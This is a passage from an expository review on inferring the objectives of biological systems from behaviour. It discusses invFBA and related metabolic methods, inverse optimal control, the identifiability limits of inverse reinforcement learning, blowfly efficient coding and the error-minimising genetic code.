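It follows that p = c₂ and q = c₁ − c₂. Prices cannot be negative, which again gives c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ 0. The total value of the limits, 10p + 6q, equals 6c₁ + 4c₂, the value of the observed rates. This equality proves that the rates are optimal. Because the rates are known here, the unknown weights and prices appear only in linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve for thousands of reactions.

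Observations under other conditions can narrow the range. Suppose the first reaction now uses twice as much of the shared capacity, so that 2v₁ + v₂ ≤ 10, and the cell switches to (0, 10). Ten units of the second reaction must then be worth at least as much as five of the first, so c₁ ≤ 2c₂. The two observations together put the first reaction's weight between one and two times the second's. This inference is valid only if the weights stay the same when conditions change, and the results for *E. coli* give some reason to doubt that they do.

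### ObjFind, BOSS and invFBA

The first of three methods based on duality was ObjFind, which Burgard and Maranas (2003) introduced in *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions*. It finds weights for the existing reactions that bring the resulting optimal rates as close as possible to the measured ones. They applied it to *E. coli* grown with and without oxygen. The reaction rates differed greatly between the two cases, but the weights were very similar, as one would expect if the objective were the same in both. Biomass production had the largest weight, 9 times the next largest with oxygen and 15 times without.

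ObjFind can give weight only to reactions that are already in the network. Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, therefore proposed BOSS, which adds a new column to S for an unknown "objective reaction". BOSS chooses the recipe of this reaction so that maximising its rate brings the other rates as close as possible to the data. Because the equations multiply the unknown recipe by the unknown rates, the problem is no longer linear, and a search can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Gianchandani and colleagues ran the search many times from random starting points, discarded the poor fits, grouped the remaining recipes by similarity and averaged the largest group.

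BOSS's developers tested it on a yeast network with 62 reactions. When they removed the biomass reaction, BOSS recovered the reaction's recipe almost perfectly, and they took this as confirmation that yeast maximises growth. But mass balance may explain the match without any maximisation, because they had supplied the measured rates of all the other reactions. If those reactions make three more units of an amino acid than they use, the missing reaction must use those three units, whatever the cell's objective is.

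In another test, Gianchandani and colleagues kept the biomass reaction in the network and left out the measured rate of one reaction at a time. Each time, they compared the recipe that BOSS found with the recipe of the reaction whose rate was missing. Biomass production gave by far the closest match, followed by the use of ATP for maintenance. This ranking is more informative, although it comes from a single set of measurements.

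Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, returned to a linear problem with a method called invFBA. It takes the measured rates as given, as in the two-reaction example. Because measurements contain errors, the rates may not be exactly optimal for any useful objective, so the method allows a gap ε between the value of the measured rates and the best possible value:

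ε = (maximum of c·v) − c·v_measured

The computer finds the weights and prices that make this gap as small as possible. The weights must add up to one, since otherwise setting them all to zero would fit any data. Many sets of weights usually remain, so a second step picks one with a small total size, which tends to give weight to only a few reactions. This makes the answer easier to read, but the preference for few weights comes from the researchers, not the cell. Zhao and colleagues therefore also calculate the full range each weight can take.

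The first test of invFBA used simulated *E. coli* whose objective was known to be growth. The method recovered growth on each of three nutrients, but other objectives fitted the rates equally well. On succinate, for example, one such objective was maximising succinate uptake, because a cell that grows as fast as possible must also take in as much of its limiting nutrient as it can. When random errors were added to the simulated rates, the method no longer recovered the true objective once the errors reached between 1 and 10 per cent of the overall size of the rates.

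In the two-reaction example, a measurement error of 0.1 can reduce a wide range of possible weights to a single precise but unreliable answer. If the true rates are (6, 4) but the observer measures (5.9, 4.1), the gap is zero only if the two weights are equal. If the observer measures (6, 3.9), the gap is zero only if the second weight is zero.

The sizes of the weights also need careful interpretation, because reaction rates differ in scale. Zhao and colleagues note that the biomass reaction typically has a rate of about 1, in its usual units, while glucose uptake has a rate of about 20. Growth therefore needs a large weight to influence the optimum at all. The ratios of 9 and 15 that Burgard and Maranas found do not by themselves show that growth is 9 or 15 times as important as anything else.

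### Bacteria after 50,000 generations

Zhao and colleagues also applied invFBA to *E. coli* from a long-running evolution experiment, in which populations had lived on glucose for 50,000 generations. Maximising growth alone was not among the best-fitting objectives for any strain, including the ancestor. This is weaker evidence against growth as the objective than it may seem, because the method keeps only the weights with the smallest gap. It would exclude growth even if the cells grew at very nearly the fastest possible rate.

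The ancestor and five evolved strains released little acetate, while the others released much more. The strains' sets of possible objectives split into the same two groups, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the low-acetate strains maximise respiration more strongly. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own finding that, for any given weight on growth, the largest possible weight on respiration was lower in the low-acetate strains.

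They explain the difference by whether each strain's enzymes could keep up with its glucose uptake. All the evolved strains took up glucose faster than the ancestor, at similar average rates in the two groups (14.8 and 15.3 millimoles per gram per hour). Only some had also evolved enzymes that could keep up with the extra sugar, and the rest released the surplus as acetate. If this explanation is right, an inferred objective that gives weight to acetate reflects a bottleneck, and selection need not have favoured acetate release. Zhao and colleagues raise the same possibility for another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, in which invFBA could assign a large weight to pyruvate release.

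A shortage of data limits all three methods. In *What do cells actually want?*, a commentary on invFBA, Feist and Palsson (2016) note that the method needs a complete set of rates, but experiments with labelled carbon measure only a few. For the evolved strains, Zhao and colleagues had to use a reduced network and calculate the full set of rates from measured ratios, so the result depends partly on the model used to estimate the unmeasured rates.

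### Probabilities for rival objectives

Some researchers list candidate objectives and estimate how strongly the data favour each one. In Bayesian scoring, they multiply each objective's prior probability by the probability of the measurements if that objective were correct. They then divide each product by the sum of the products for all the candidates to get that objective's posterior probability.

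*Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs* (Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes an early application in which Knorr and colleagues scored five objectives for *E. coli* growing on succinate. Minimising the production of redox potential, roughly the rate at which the cell generates molecules that carry electrons, scored best. Maximising growth fitted the acetate data better, so the ranking could depend on which measurements the researchers counted.

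The candidate objectives' shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one objective can score highly only because the others are worse. The choice of candidates therefore matters, and the usual one, maximum growth, is not always suitable. *Genome-scale metabolic model of Rhodococcus jostii RHA1 (iMT1174) to study the accumulation* examines a soil bacterium that stores carbon when it runs short of nitrogen. Maximum growth is a poor guide to the cells' behaviour under those conditions because they make no new biomass, so the study evaluates seven objectives to find a better one.

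Tajparast and Frigon (2018), in *Predicting the accumulation of storage compounds by Rhodococcus jostii RHA1*, used Bayesian scoring to choose between sets of reaction rates that allow equally fast growth. They grew the bacterium in six-hour cycles of feast and famine. It might use the rates with the smallest total, which would save enzymes. Or it might use the rates that change least between feast and famine, which would avoid rebuilding its enzymes every few hours. The second rule better predicted the mixture of compounds the cells stored. Experiments with labelled carbon gave this rule some independent support, because the central reactions ran at similar rates in both phases when the food was acetate.

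Researchers can also judge an objective by what it implies for the rest of the organism's life. Schnitzer, Österberg and Cvijovic (2022), in *The choice of the objective function in flux balance analysis is crucial*, tested several objectives in a simulation of ageing yeast. Many simulated cells divided at most twice unless maximum growth was one of the objectives, in which case some reached the 20 to 30 divisions typical of real yeast. This is a weak test of growth, however, because a cell has to grow before it can divide. The simulation's standard settings also came from a cell that maximised growth, which gave that objective an advantage.

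### Arm movements and the cost of errors

The hawk study left out combinations of time and energy because the researchers did not know how the birds would weigh the two. Inverse optimal control estimates such weights from recorded movements. The computer tries a set of weights, solves the forward problem to find the best movement under those weights, and measures how far that movement is from the recorded one. It then adjusts the weights and repeats until the distance stops shrinking.

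Berret and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, applied this method to people reaching for a bar, which they could touch at any point along its length. Many cost functions predict similar paths to a fixed target, but they can differ in where on the bar the hand should arrive. The average movements fitted best with a combination of two costs:

w₁ × (mechanical work done at the joints) + w₂ × (squared acceleration of the joints, added up over the movement)

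The first term favours saving energy and the second favours smooth movement. A combination can always fit at least as well as either term, since one weight can be zero, so a better fit alone is modest evidence that people weigh both. The evidence would be stronger if the same weights predicted movements from new starting positions. Weights can also differ between groups. Banga and Sager cite Hatz, who found that people with cerebral palsy optimise different objectives from a control group when they walk, and discussed how this could inform treatment.

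In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) measured how people penalise errors of different sizes. In models of movement, the penalty for an error usually grows with its square, so that missing by 4 centimetres is 16 times as bad as missing by 1. To test this, the researchers had people aim at a target on a screen while a computer added random errors, which were skewed so that the best place to aim would depend on the loss function.

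Suppose that four shots in five land 1 centimetre to the left of where a person aims, and the fifth lands 4 centimetres to the right. These errors average zero. If the penalty is the square of the error, the person should aim straight at the target. If the penalty is the size of the error, the person should aim 1 centimetre to the right, so that four shots in five hit the target exactly and the fifth misses by 5 centimetres. For penalties between these two, the best aim is somewhere in between.

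Körding and Wolpert changed how lopsided the errors were and inferred the cost function from the shifts in people's aim. The cost rose roughly with the square of the error for small errors but more slowly for large ones, so squared error exaggerates how much people mind large misses. When they described the cost with a single power of the error, the best exponent was about 1.7, which in the example would mean aiming about 0.4 centimetres to the right.

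### Inferring the constraints as well

Most of these methods assume that the researcher knows the constraints. Banga and Sager's generalised inverse optimal control treats them as unknowns too. Given data η, it looks for an objective φ, a feasible set Y and an option y* that

minimise D(y*, η), where y* is the option in Y that minimises φ

Here D is the distance between the optimum and the data. The objective can be a weighted sum of candidates, and it can change partway through the observations. The equations for how the system changes over time can also contain unknown parts.

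Banga and Sager discuss a pathway in which three enzymes turn a nutrient into a product. If the cell minimises the time this takes and can hold only a limited total amount of enzyme, it should produce the enzymes in successive pulses. Klipp and colleagues had predicted this kind of pattern, and later experiments on gene expression confirmed it. The pulses depend on both the objective and the limit, so a researcher who started from the pulses would have to infer both.

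Each additional unknown makes the data easier to fit, even with the wrong model. To guard against this, Banga and Sager recommend estimating the model from one part of the data and testing it on another, as is done in data science. In Barlow's case, that would mean inferring an objective and a limit from some insects and predicting the lenses of the rest.

Because measured reaction rates are scarce, Lin and colleagues' method, SCOOTI, uses a metabolic model to estimate a cell's rates from data on gene activity, including data from single cells. It also calculates the set of rates that would be best for producing each of many substances, and looks for the mixture of these sets that comes closest to the estimated rates. It takes the proportions in that mixture as the cell's objective.

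Estimating the objective from data is useful for cells such as neurons and muscle cells, which are unlikely to be maximising growth. SCOOTI distinguished dividing cells from resting ones, and the objectives it inferred for embryonic cells spread their weights over more substances at the earliest stages than later. But gene activity is an imperfect guide to enzyme activity, so an apparent change in a cell's objective may partly reflect errors in the estimated reaction rates.

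## Why different objectives can fit the same behaviour

Noisy or incomplete data can lead researchers to the wrong objective. Even with perfect data, they would still have to choose between objectives, because many can share the same optimum.

Suppose an animal chooses from a feasible set Y that the researcher knows exactly, and always picks the option y*. If the animal maximises an objective φ, then

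φ(y*) ≥ φ(y) for every option y in Y

The observation shows only that y* ranks highest among the options in Y. It does not show how the other options rank, how much worse they are, or how the animal would value an option outside Y. For the cell with two reactions, such inequalities left a wide range of possible weights, and the range would be far wider without the assumption that the objective is a weighted sum. Using the inequalities also requires assuming that the animal maximises something, makes no mistakes and knows what each option will bring.

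### Objectives that rank the options in the same way

Since a honeybee's efficiency equals G/C − 1, a bee that maximises it also maximises G/C. Maximising the square or logarithm of G/C would give the same best load. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the alternatives express the same preference. Amin and Singh (2016) call it representational in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations differ from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 only in the unit and the zero point.

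Choices between gambles reveal more about an objective than choices between guaranteed amounts. Suppose a bird can have a guaranteed 9 joules or an even chance of 0 or 20. If it maximises its average energy, it should gamble, because the gamble averages 10. If it maximises the average square root of its energy, it should take the 9 joules, because √9 is 3 and the square root averages only 2.2 for the gamble. Both objectives rank guaranteed amounts in the same order, so choices between those amounts could not distinguish them. Only changing an objective's unit or zero point preserves every preference between gambles.

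Objectives for a sequence of decisions can look very different and still produce the same behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how to infer such objectives. A state is the agent's situation, such as a bird's location, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The objective is the sum of the rewards from each step, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

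Suppose a migrating bird can fly from A to C directly, for a reward of 5, or stop at B, for rewards of 2 on the first leg and 4 on the second. Ignoring the discount, the stop is better by 6 to 5. Now add 10 to the reward for reaching B and subtract 10 from the reward for leaving it. The two legs are then worth 12 and −6, which still add up to 6. The new objective makes B look like the main attraction, but the best route to C is the same. In general, one can choose any function Φ of the state and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

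R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing the best policy.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how many unknowns remain in the objective when an agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. With n states and k actions in each, the objective consists of nk rewards. The probabilities of the k actions in each state add up to one, so a complete record of the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. For an animal with 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards and 20 independent observed numbers, which leaves 10 unknowns.

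A researcher can assign any value to each state, meaning the total reward the animal can expect from that state onwards, and still find rewards that fit the animal's policy exactly. Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot separate what an animal gains now from what it expects to gain later. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that better statistics would not help, because the rival objectives produce data with exactly the same distribution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to states that vary continuously, such as a bird's fuel load.

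### Objectives that make everything optimal

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether observations of an optimal controller could reveal the costs it minimises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took up the question for sequences of decisions, partly to find out what natural systems optimise. They derived an exact condition for a policy π to be optimal. When each state has its own reward, the condition is

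(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R is the list of rewards, and I is the identity matrix. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state if the agent takes action a, and P_π is the corresponding table for the observed policy. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under that policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the observed action as under any other.

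Consider an animal that can stay in its patch or move between patches 1 and 2. It always goes to patch 1 and stays there. Let the rewards be r₁ and r₂, and the discount factor 0.9. The value of patch 1 is r₁ + 0.9r₁ + 0.81r₁ + …, which adds up to 10r₁. The value of patch 2 is r₂ + 9r₁, because the animal leaves for patch 1 after one step. Ng and Russell's condition requires the first value to be at least as large as the second, which gives

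r₁ ≥ r₂

Rewards of (1, 0), (1, 0.99) and (−5, −6) all satisfy this condition, and so do rewards of (0, 0).

A reward of zero in every state satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment, because it makes the left side zero, and 0 ≥ 0. An agent that gains nothing from any state has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so whatever it does is optimal. Any constant reward has the same effect. Amin and Singh note that further observations cannot exclude indifference, since an indifferent agent could happen to behave exactly like one with strong preferences.

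To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule selects (1, 0) for the two patches. The animal's behaviour fits (1, 0.99) equally well, so the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher, as does the preference for few weights in invFBA.

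A researcher can also construct an objective to fit any observed behaviour by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the animal does in each state and 0 to anything else. This is still possible when choices are noisy, because under the standard model of noisy choice, any policy that uses every action at least occasionally is exactly optimal for some reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that this reward need not be the agent's own if the agent does not choose as the model assumes. If the objective can take any form, a perfect fit is not evidence that the agent optimises anything.

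### Objectives and mistakes

The honeybees' partial loads counted against net rate as their currency, but bees that were trying to maximise net rate and consistently left too early by mistake would have behaved the same way.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the explanation of a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner represents everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and errors. A pair fits the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

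Such a planner seems contrived, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. They found three contrived pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
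- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes.

The argument starts with the shortest program that outputs a planner and reward that fit the behaviour. A small addition makes this program apply the planner to the reward and output π. Another small addition turns π into any one of the three contrived pairs, so none of them needs a program much longer than the shortest one.

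Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish an objective from its opposite. If a planner p with reward R fits the behaviour, so does a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would, paired with the reward −R. For example, a bee's efficient behaviour could come from trying to be efficient and succeeding, or from trying to be inefficient and failing. The second pair is almost as simple as the first, because its description adds little more than two minus signs.

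The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that any realistic account of a person would be longer than the contrived ones, since it would have to specify the strength of many biases.

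They conclude that researchers need assumptions about what an agent wants or how well it plans, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these. In biology, Maynard Smith's working assumption that nature optimises is one such assumption. It rules out the explanation that a bee aims to be inefficient and fails. Data on crop loads cannot test this assumption, but other evidence might, such as a finding that colonies with more efficient foragers raise more offspring.

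### Constraints and beliefs

A wrong constraint can have the same effect as a wrong objective. Suppose an animal gains 12h − h² units of energy by feeding for h hours. Its gain would peak at 6 hours, but it stops after 4. It might be maximising energy and have only 4 hours of daylight. Or it might have all day but face predators, with each hour of feeding carrying a risk as harmful as losing 4 units of energy. It would then maximise 12h − h² − 4h, which also peaks at 4 hours. The 4 units per hour is the shadow price of the time limit, the same quantity that linear programming assigns to the limits on a cell's reactions.

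Freedman and colleagues found that when researchers are wrong about which options an agent has, the error in the objective they infer is sometimes catastrophic (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

The animal's beliefs are another unknown. Suppose a deer hears a rustle that might be a wolf. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and if the deer stays when there is a wolf, it loses L units on average. If the deer puts the probability of a wolf at q, it should run when qL is greater than 1. A deer that runs might be treating a wolf as unlikely but very dangerous (q = 0.01, L = 200) or as more likely but less dangerous (q = 0.1, L = 20). The product is 2 in both cases, so an observer can't determine q or L from seeing the deer run.

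Körding and Wolpert avoided this problem in their aiming experiment. Their computer generated the errors, so they knew what errors people should expect if they had learned from the task. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) instead infers an agent's beliefs. The method assumes that the agent understands the basic structure of a task but may be wrong about its details. The study applies it to simulated agents that catch fireflies in a virtual world.

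### Information and errors in the fly's visual system

Barlow proposed that sensory neurons transmit as much information as they can. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) treat information as one of many possible objectives. Their models have four parts: the stimuli an animal expects, the way neurons respond to them, a limit on those responses, and a loss, which measures how undesirable the animal's remaining uncertainty is.

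They illustrate the importance of the loss with a stimulus that varies in two directions, such as the horizontal and vertical position of an object. Before the neurons respond, the uncertainty in each direction has a standard deviation of 10. Three possible encoders reduce it by different amounts:

| Encoder | Remaining standard deviations | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
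| 2 | 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

The information gained depends on the product of the standard deviations, so the first encoder transmits the most, even though it provides no information about the second direction. The second encoder is best if the loss is the sum of the standard deviations. The third is best if the loss is the sum of their squares, which penalises a large uncertainty in either direction more heavily. All three losses are reasonable, and a researcher who considered only one would judge two of the encoders inefficient.

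Park and Pillow also reanalysed a classic 1981 experiment in which Simon Laughlin measured how large monopolar cells in the blowfly's visual system respond to sudden changes in contrast. A cell can produce only a limited range of distinguishable responses, and it transmits the most information if it uses all of them equally often. Its response should therefore rise steeply over common contrasts and slowly over rare ones. For example, a contrast higher than 70 per cent of those in the fly's surroundings should produce 70 per cent of the full response. Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes and found that the cells' response curve closely matched this prediction. Many neuroscientists regard the result as the first experimental confirmation of Barlow's theory.

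Park and Pillow compared information maximisation with a family of rival losses, in which misjudging a contrast by e carries a penalty of e^p. When p = 2, this is the squared error. As p approaches zero, the size of an error matters less, and the best code approaches the one that maximises information. They tried exponents from 0.5 to 4, and 0.5 fitted best. Its predictions typically differed from the measured responses by 0.015 of the full range, compared with 0.051 for maximum information.

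The two predicted curves look similar, but they imply that the cell uses its response range differently. If the cell maximised information, every response level would be equally common in natural scenes. With the measured curve, intermediate responses are more common than extreme ones, which makes sense if large errors are worse than small ones. If a cell used every level equally, each extreme response would cover a wide span of rare contrasts, which could lead to large errors in estimating those contrasts. Spreading more levels over the extremes reduces these errors, but the cell then uses each of those levels less often.

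The better fit is still limited evidence for the new loss. Park and Pillow compared the curves at ten points read off Laughlin's published figure. They chose the exponent to fit those points, and because maximum information is the limiting case of their family, the best fit in the family could not be worse than the fit for maximum information. The best exponent was also the smallest they tried above zero, so a value such as 0.3 might fit better. The result also depends on the scale used for contrast, because errors that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another.

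Some support comes from Schaffner and colleagues, who calculated which code would bring an animal the most reward if it repeatedly had to choose the better of two options. They arrived at the same exponent of 0.5 without using the fly data. However, a cell so early in the visual system serves many other tasks. Laughlin's evidence that the cells suit the contrasts in the fly's surroundings holds under either loss, but the reanalysis undermines the inference that the cells therefore maximise information, because another objective predicts a similar curve and fits better.

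A second blowfly neuron, H1, responds to horizontal motion, and its inferred loss depends on the assumed beliefs. The best exponent is 5.75 if the cell is assumed to be optimised for the motion the experimenters displayed, which followed a normal distribution. If it is instead assumed to be optimised for a distribution with more frequent extremes, like the rapid turns of a fly in free flight, the best exponent is 8.5 and the response curve fits better. Yet the two versions predict almost the same overall probability for each response, differing by at most 0.008. Park and Pillow therefore treat these exponents as descriptions of one recording and do not claim to have found the neuron's real loss.

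### The charge of just-so stories

A researcher who can adjust the beliefs, the constraint and the loss after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this criticism of Bayesian models of the mind. These models treat perception and thought as near-optimal reasoning from uncertain evidence. Bowers and Davis called them "just-so" stories, arguing that modellers could alter the assumed beliefs and losses in so many ways that no result could count against the models. They added that simpler models, which did not assume optimal reasoning, usually predicted the data just as well. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, similarly notes that researchers can rarely observe the assumed beliefs directly and often fit them to the data afterwards.

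In a reply the same year, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not compared them with specific alternatives. They also distinguished the Bayesian framework, a set of tools for building models, from the individual models, which make predictions that can fail.

This reply resembles Maynard Smith's defence of optimality models and has the same weakness. An individual model can fail only if something other than the data it explains determines its parts. Körding and Wolpert's model meets this standard fairly well, because the experimenters controlled the errors. The model of H1 does not, because its assumed beliefs and exponent could both be adjusted to fit a single curve. Park and Pillow accept that their framework has many adjustable parts, that present data probably cannot determine them, and that different combinations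 of constraint and loss can explain the same neuron.

### Narrowing the candidates

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that researchers do not need to find a single objective when every objective that fits the data gives the same answer to their question. They call an objective partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set, and they work out what that set contains for several kinds of data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) describes a recent shift towards estimating the whole set, much as invFBA calculates the full range of each weight. The set is even larger if the objective can change over time.

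Ambiguity about the objective matters more when conditions change. Suppose a bird visits a patch where it is equally likely to find seeds or insects. From its visits, we can infer only that the patch is worth about 5 units on average. Seeds might be worth 10 and insects nothing, or the reverse. If nine finds in ten are seeds the next year, the patch is worth 9 units under the first objective and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards depend on an action's outcome, an objective inferred under one set of probabilities can imply anything about the actions whose probabilities change.

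By the same logic, watching the bird in the second year would show which objective was wrong. Amin and Singh used this idea to develop a method for choosing environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place x, and sometimes passes another place y on the way. Its route doesn't show whether y has any value to it. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that y does have value. In a third, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives an idea of their relative values.

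If the experimenter can design any environment, a few are enough to identify the agent's objective. The first experiments offer the agent choices between pairs of states, and each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar series finds the worst. Next, the agent in each remaining state can either stay or accept a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which it switches give the value of that state on a scale from 0 to 1, and each experiment halves the uncertainty for all the states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.001, the procedure takes about 24 experiments.

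Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 units, five were worth 1 each and the rest were worth nothing. The best analysis based on a single maze got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5 units. The experimenter could recover the values effectively by choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

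Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that sometimes choose worse actions. Observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment, determines its rewards up to a constant. In biology, a discount factor can represent the chance of surviving to the next step, so populations with the same needs but different death rates might in principle provide the two discount factors.

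These results assume that the agent's objective stays the same across environments and that researchers have the right model of its mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments need not help if the mistakes can take any form. With the right model, researchers can use mistakes to infer how strongly an animal prefers one food to another. If it never made a mistake, they could infer only which food it preferred. Under the standard model of noisy choice, an animal that picks the better of two foods 99 per cent of the time has a preference about 4.6 times as strong as one that picks it 73 per cent of the time. But if the animals differ in how carefully they choose, researchers can infer little about their preferences from these percentages. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred objective,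 and better models to smaller ones.

Measuring the constraints separately rules out some explanations without new observations of behaviour. If the animal that stopped feeding after 4 hours had 10 hours of daylight, lack of daylight cannot be the reason. Similarly, a measured limit on oxygen uptake ruled out the adjusted model in which *E. coli* maximised biomass yield. Researchers can often measure an animal's surroundings too, as Laughlin did when he recorded the contrasts in natural scenes. This left the loss as the main unknown.

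Researchers can separate the remaining explanations by testing their predictions under conditions not used in the fitting. Suppose the feeding animal could be either short of time or avoiding predators. If food becomes twice as plentiful, its gain is 24h − 2h². An animal with a 4-hour limit will still stop after 4 hours, but one for which the risk of predators offsets 4 units of gain per hour will continue for 5. To test the explanations of the blowfly's visual cells, researchers could measure the contrasts in another insect's habitat and predict its response curve twice, once for maximum information and once with the exponent fixed at 0.5, before recording from its cells.

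## How to judge whether a system is near an optimum

Even if researchers find the right objective and constraints, no real system will be exactly at the optimum of their model, because individuals differ, measurements contain errors, and chance affects both evolution and development. Researchers can still ask whether a system is close to the optimum, but the answer depends on how they measure closeness and which alternatives they consider.

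### Distance in performance and in structure

A system's distance from an optimum can be measured in structure, as how far its parts are from their optimal sizes, positions or rates, or in performance, as how much worse it does on the objective than the best option would. A system can perform almost perfectly even though its structure is measurably different from the optimum. In Barlow's model of the insect eye, a lens 10 per cent wider than the optimum adds only about 0.5 per cent to the total blur, while one twice the optimal width adds 25 per cent. Most smooth objectives behave like this because they are nearly flat close to the optimum, where doubling a small distance in structure makes the loss in performance about four times as large.

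A system's structural distance from a computed optimum is misleading when several structures are equally good. In flux balance analysis, many sets of reaction rates can reach the same maximum, so a cell's rates may be optimal even if they are far from the set a computer finds. *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* avoids this problem by measuring performance. It calculates the most biomass the model can produce when the ratios at its branch points match those measured in the cell, and divides this by the most it can produce without that restriction.

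A percentage of the maximum still needs something to compare it with. Reaching 97 per cent is impressive if most alternatives reach 20 per cent, but not if they reach 96. Researchers therefore often use a comparison set, a collection of alternatives, usually random ones, whose performance they calculate in the same way. They can rank the real system within this set. They can also calculate how far it has come from a typical random alternative towards the optimum:

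(random average − real cost) / (random average − lowest possible cost)

This score is 0 for a system no better than the random average and 1 for an optimal one. A system can rank above every random alternative in a large sample and still score low if much better options exist but are rare.

### The genetic code and random codes

The genetic code is the table cells use to translate genes into proteins. Each codon, a sequence of three bases, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". There are 64 codons, of which three mean "stop", so most amino acids have several. An error in a single base can put the wrong amino acid into a protein, which probably does less harm if the two amino acids are chemically similar. One hypothesis is that the code minimises the effect of such errors. A common measure of the cost is the average of

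(r − r′)²

where r and r′ are the values of some chemical property for the amino acids of two codons that differ in one base. Leaving out the stop codons, there are 263 such pairs.

Haig and Hurst (1991), in *A quantitative measure of error minimization in the genetic code*, calculated the average effect of single-base changes on four amino acid properties: polar requirement (how an amino acid interacts with water), hydropathy (a related measure), molecular volume and isoelectric point. They compared the natural code with random codes that had the same redundancy. *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* explains how to make such codes. The 61 amino acid codons stay in their 20 natural groups, the stop codons stay fixed, and a computer randomly reassigns the amino acids to the groups.

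Only two of 10,000 random codes did better than the natural code on polar requirement. Goldman (1993) notes in *Further Results on Error Minimization in the Genetic Code* that the natural code was not notably superior on the other three properties. Testing four properties makes a high rank by chance more likely, but the probability of ranking this high on at least one would still be only about one in 1,000. The result is therefore good evidence that the assignments are not random with respect to polar requirement. It is weaker evidence that the code minimises harm to proteins, because that conclusion also depends on how well polar requirement represents the harm.

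In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst raised the sample to a million random codes and gave more weight to the kinds of error that occur more often. Only one random code did better than the natural one, so they called the natural code "one in a million". Measuring so high a rank required the larger sample, but the weights produced most of the improvement. Without them, about one random code in 10,000 did better.

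Twenty amino acids can be assigned to 20 groups of codons in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so if one in a million of these codes is better than the natural code, there are about 2.4 trillion better codes. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single better code found by sampling. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 billion better codes to 14 trillion. *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* (Novozhilov and Koonin, 2009) accordingly describes the code as highly but not optimally robust.

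The rank also depends on how researchers build the random codes. In the natural code, codons for the same amino acid usually differ only in the third base, so many errors in that base have no effect. Random codes that keep these groups of codons share this advantage. If researchers instead assigned amino acids to individual codons at random, the natural code would look even more exceptional, but much of its lead would come from the grouping.

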